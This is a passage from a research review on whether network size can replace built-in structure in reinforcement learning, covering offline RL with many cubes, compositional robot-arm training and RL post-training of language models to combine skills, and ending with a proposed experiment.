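The residual blocks come from 2025 work by Kevin Wang and colleagues on goal-reaching networks with up to 1,000 layers. Bortkiewicz and colleagues cite it among several studies in which larger networks greatly improved online learning.

Size has helped less in offline learning with many objects. For *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions for each of four difficult OGBench tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks were rearranging eight cubes, solving puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. In the robot-arm tasks, a billion transitions contain about 10 million separate actions such as moving a cube or pressing a button.

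The researchers made the problem as easy as they could in other respects by giving the agents exact positions and removing test goals that might require generalisation beyond the data. The tests therefore show whether a plain network can master many objects after training with the same number.

The first experiments tested four standard methods: imitation, IQL, CRL and SAC+BC, a TD method that penalises the policy for departing from recorded actions. Each used MLPs with four layers of 1,024 units. Even with a billion transitions, none solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with eight cubes. Similar data from the same scripted policy were enough for easier versions with two cubes and 16 buttons, so the data do not seem to be the problem.

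Next they made the networks for SAC+BC up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. The larger networks did better on some tasks but did not master them, and success sometimes levelled off or fell. The task with eight cubes remained unsolved. Eight other changes, including larger batches, more critics and training for five times as long, did not solve the problem either.

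One of these changes was to replace the MLPs with transformers of 3 million and 41 million parameters, which helped on some tasks but often performed much worse than the methods described below. Unlike the Entity Interaction Transformer, these transformers first convert the whole scene into one long vector, then cut it into 8 or 16 pieces and apply attention to the pieces. A piece does not correspond to a cube, so the network does not apply the same weights to every cube, and the order of the cubes can affect its output. The experiment therefore shows that attention alone does not make up for the missing structure, but not how an entity-based network would perform with a billion transitions.

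### Shorter chains of estimates

Park and colleagues suspected that the horizon, the number of steps over which an agent has to learn, was the main obstacle. They tested this on a simulated combination lock with H states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared one-step TD learning with a version that adds up the rewards from 64 steps before using its own estimate. With H = 4,096, the value of the first state depends on a chain of about 4,096 estimates in one-step learning, but only 64 in the 64-step version.

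As the lock became longer, one-step learning lost accuracy faster than 64-step learning. Both satisfied their own update rules about equally well, but the one-step value estimates were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks hardly reduced these errors, whereas 64-step updates reduced them without a larger network.

On the OGBench tasks, TD updates over several steps also helped in many cases, but with eight cubes it was hard to succeed at all without a policy that proposes waypoints. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of value estimates and the distance over which the policy has to act. An imitation model generates several possible waypoints n steps ahead, and a value function picks the best one:

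Q(sₜ, sₜ₊ₙ, g) ← rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ, g)

The value function treats the waypoint sₜ₊ₙ as an action, and a second imitation policy then moves towards it. SHARSA and a variant of it, using networks of the original size, were the only methods with useful success on all four tasks, but they did not master all of them. In Jeon and Lee's later comparison, SHARSA solved 15 per cent of the test episodes with eight cubes.

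These results can be reconciled with those from the grid, where network size mattered more than the learning rule, if size helps mainly with short tasks in familiar states. An episode on the grid lasts 100 steps, while one in the giant humanoid maze can last 4,000. A larger network may generalise better between similar states, but this does not stop errors from building up along a long chain of estimates. CRL, which does not build estimates on other estimates, did much better than the other standard methods in the humanoid maze.

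### Which combinations a robot needs to practise

Choosing the training tasks carefully can also replace some of the structure in a network. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many combinations of sub-tasks a simulated robot arm needs to be trained on in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, using imitation rather than reinforcement learning. In their main task, the arm picks up one of four objects, puts it in one of four containers and presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. The policy is a transformer that receives the full instruction and camera images. Its image encoder was pretrained, but the rest of the network was trained from scratch.

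The researchers varied the number of training tasks while keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. Every object, container and button appeared in at least one training task. In one series of runs, success on the remaining combinations was 0.8 per cent after training on 4 tasks, 23.9 per cent after 8 and 82.3 per cent after 16.

Success on a new task depended largely on how many of its three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) had appeared in training. The policy usually did better if more of them had. There are 3 × 16 = 48 possible pairs and each task covers three, so covering all of them takes at least 16 tasks. One way to do it with exactly 16 is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3 and create one task for each combination of object and container. The task's button number is the remainder when the sum of the object and container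 numbers is divided by 4.

After training on 16 tasks that covered every pair once, the policy succeeded in 78.2 per cent of episodes on the other 48 tasks. A policy trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6 per cent overall. When there were few demonstrations in total, training on the smaller set gave better results because each task had more of them.

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the policy's error can grow between training and test. Let p be the distribution in training and q the distribution in the test, lᵢ one part of the instruction, l₋ᵢ the other parts, l the whole instruction, z the scene and a the action. If the loss never exceeds M, then

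increase in loss ≤ M (‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖ + E‖q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)‖ + E‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖)

The first term measures whether each part is equally common in training and test. The second measures whether the parts occur in the same combinations, and the third measures whether the same instruction leads to the same scenes and actions.

The second term can be calculated for a test that uses all 64 tasks equally often. If training covers only four tasks, with each object always paired with its own container and button, then each object appears with one combination of container and button in training and with 16 in the test. The difference is (1 − 1/16) + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875, on a scale with a maximum of 2. With the 16 tasks that cover every pair, the difference is still 4 × (1/4 − 1/16) + 12 × 1/16 = 1.5. The bound improves only slightly, although success on new combinations rises from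 almost zero to 78 per cent. Most of the improvement must therefore come from how the network generalises from pairs to triples, which the bound does not describe.

### Skills without steering

The researchers used the set of four tasks to find out what a failing policy lacks. A policy trained on these tasks succeeded on only 0.4 per cent of episodes with other combinations. They then continued training it with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and its success rate rose to 54.7 per cent. Training from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations gave much worse results. They conclude that the policy had already learned to handle each object, container and button, but not how to select them according to the instruction.

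This resembles the shortcuts that Ghugare and colleagues found in imitation learning. In the four tasks, the object alone determines the container and the button, so a policy can ignore the rest of the instruction without making a mistake. However, the policy had seen every test task once before it reached 54.7 per cent, so that result is not zero-shot.

Wang and colleagues also tested a structured policy, which receives only the part of the instruction that applies at the moment. It generalised well from few training tasks when the parts were independent. In another test, the arm had to put two objects in different containers, but the instruction named only the second container. The structured policy did not receive that name while placing the first object, so it lacked the information needed to keep that container free. A policy given the full instruction learned to do this much more reliably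 when the training tasks covered every pair of first object and second container. SMORL, which works on one sub-goal at a time, had a similar weakness with adjacent targets.

All 64 tasks in the main experiment use the same three skills in the same order, so it tests new combinations of known attributes, not skill stitching or extrapolation. Wang and colleagues say that longer tasks may require training on combinations of three or more parts. They leave to future work pretrained vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot actions.

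### Composing functions in language models

More direct evidence on pretraining comes from language models. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a pretrained model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters or adding brackets, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had to predict the output without running any code. Level 1 problems use one function, Level 2 problems apply one function to the output of another, and so on.

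In the first stage of training, the model saw the definitions of the 25 functions and learned each function separately by imitating its own correct solutions. In the second stage, it practised either single functions or combinations of two, without seeing the definitions. This stage used only some of the functions, and the tests used the others. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for a correct final answer.

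| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation of correct solutions with two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 per cent but did not teach the model to combine them. Only reinforcement learning on two-function problems generalised to longer chains, with about 15 per cent accuracy on four functions. Imitation training on the same problems did not work well.

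Yuan and colleagues also found that, on three-function problems, more than half of the responses from the unsuccessful versions ignored the combination. After reinforcement learning on two functions, this mistake disappeared, and most failures came from computing a single function wrongly. If the model had applied each function correctly 90 per cent of the time, it would have solved 0.9³ = 73 per cent of these problems, but it solved only 27 per cent. As with the cubes, the individual steps seem to become less reliable in a longer task.

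The ability to combine skills also carried over to Countdown, a task in which a model must reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic operations. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved about 17 per cent of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on combined string functions, it solved 35 per cent, although it had never practised longer Countdown problems. A model without the basic skills failed completely after the same training.

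### Skills practised only separately

Results on the OMEGA benchmark are less favourable. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on pairs of mathematical skills separately, but never on problems that needed both. For example, the model might practise finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial, then be tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. It improved strongly on the separate skills, but in almost all cases the improvement did not carry over to the combined problems.

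Sun and colleagues designed the combined problems so that applying one skill after the other would not be enough. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the lack of combinations in the training. Their own model also failed when it was trained only on single functions.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write simulation programs with one feature each, such as a moving box or gravity. Its success rate on programs that needed two features together rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 per cent, although training had included no combinations. The paper suggests that code is easier to combine because the model can merge two pieces of a program without needing a new line of reasoning.

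*Select and Improve* (2026) found the opposite when it used reinforcement learning on problems that chained together three to five calculations. The model already had the separate skills, but reinforcement learning improved it only if it had first imitated some two-part examples. A possible reason is that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward. Yuan and colleagues trained on shorter chains, and their model already solved about 5 per cent of three-function problems before reinforcement learning.

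Other work from 2026 also supports training on combined tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that such training also improves the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared models of different sizes on mathematical problems with three linked parts. The models had been trained with reinforcement learning on either ordinary problems or problems with two linked parts.

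| Parameters | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Larger models generally did better, but the smallest model with two-part training beat the largest one without it. Two-part training also reduced the difference between the 4-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models from about 30 percentage points to 11. In this range, the choice of training problems mattered about as much as more than tripling the model's size.

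### Better ranking or new ability

Reinforcement learning may make a model choose correct answers more often without enabling it to find new ones. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. On problems with five string functions, Yuan and colleagues found that the model trained on combinations led the original model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts, so the original model did not catch up by trying more often.

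In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) obtained a different result on four older language tests. In one of them, SCAN, a model translates commands into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. One version of SCAN tests whether a model trained on short action sequences can produce longer ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced 11.9 per cent of the longer sequences correctly. Further training with a reward for the correct final sequence raised this to 18.5 per cent, or to 23.4 per cent when the reward also gave credit for partly correct sequences. Gains on the other tests were mostly smaller, about 1 to 6 percentage points.

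However, all versions solved about 24 per cent of the long sequences when given ten attempts. Reinforcement learning had mainly made the model rank correct answers first. Fu and Liu also found that the fine-tuned model's mistakes contained more fragments common in the training data, which suggests it had learned to repeat familiar sequences.

The two studies' results may differ because of how the models answer. Yuan and colleagues' model writes out its reasoning, so it can apply one function, write down the result and continue from there. In Fu and Liu's examples, the output is only the final sequence. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results are better evidence about training methods than about what the largest models can do.

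### Composition in text and on a table

In this research, as in control, "composition" covers several abilities. The work closest to extrapolation is *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), which treats each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle problems with more numbers than in training, and trees of new shapes. It learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, one-sided ones. It remained unreliable on expressions such as a − (b × (c − d)), where most of the calculation is on the right, even when they needed no more levels of calculation than ones it solved reliably.

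| Work | What is new in the test | Closest ability in control |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Longer chains of functions | Joining more steps in one task |
| Sun and colleagues | Two skills in one problem | Skill stitching |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | Two features in one program | Skill stitching |
| Park, Kaur and Arora | More numbers and new tree shapes | Extrapolation |
| Fu and Liu, long SCAN sequences | Longer action sequences | Longer tasks with familiar objects |

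Composing string functions only partly matches manipulating cubes. The expression func_15(func_16(x)) specifies which function comes first, whereas a policy controlling an arm that has to push one cube and stack another must infer the order from the scene. The output of a string function is also exact, so if the first answer is correct, the next function receives a valid input. A cube that ends up a centimetre off its target, however, may count as correctly placed but still make the next stack unstable. Functions also do not obstruct each other, so the string problems have no counterpart to crowding.

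Unlike the plain networks used for cubes, language models have a built-in ability to process additional items, much as entity-based policies do. A transformer applies the same weights to every word, and a problem with six numbers is just a longer text than one with three. Nested function calls are also common in computer code, so a pretrained model was probably trained on many of them, even though the functions in the experiment were new. These results support the idea that practice on small combinations can help a network solve larger ones if it can already process them. They provide little evidence that size can replace the structure that makes this processing possible.

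### Matching a plain network with an entity-based one

None of these experiments trains a large plain network and an entity-based one on the same data and then tests both with more objects, which would be the most direct way to answer the question. Such an experiment could train both networks, at sizes from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, on the same recordings of three cubes and then test them with one to six. Both should use the same learning rule and the same waypoints, if any, because Park and colleagues showed that these strongly affect results in long tasks.

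The plain network would need a fair way to process the extra cubes. Instead of using ordinary padding, the experimenter could assign the three cubes to random slots among six, which allows 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 arrangements of every scene. This would train all the weights. The network could then learn from data that the order of the cubes does not matter, though it would still not have seen six cubes at once.

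Size and varied data could replace the built-in structure if the plain network matched the entity-based one on six cubes as both grew. If it matched it only on three cubes, the structure would still be adding something that size does not.

A simpler version could train a plain critic on three boxes and test it on six in the grid of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, where such a critic can already process any number of boxes. Running Quarters with the larger critic would also show whether size helps in the test where TD learning had its clearest advantage.

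To test the effect of pretraining, a researcher could train a pretrained vision-language-action model and an identical network with random starting weights on the same three-cube demonstrations, then test both on six cubes. However, the pretraining data may already include tables with six cubes. Yuan and colleagues avoided a similar problem by inventing functions with meaningless names. A robotic equivalent could use objects with invented rules, such as blocks that slide only when a certain switch is on. If the pretrained model still did better with these objects, familiarity with ordinary scenes could not fully explain its advantage.
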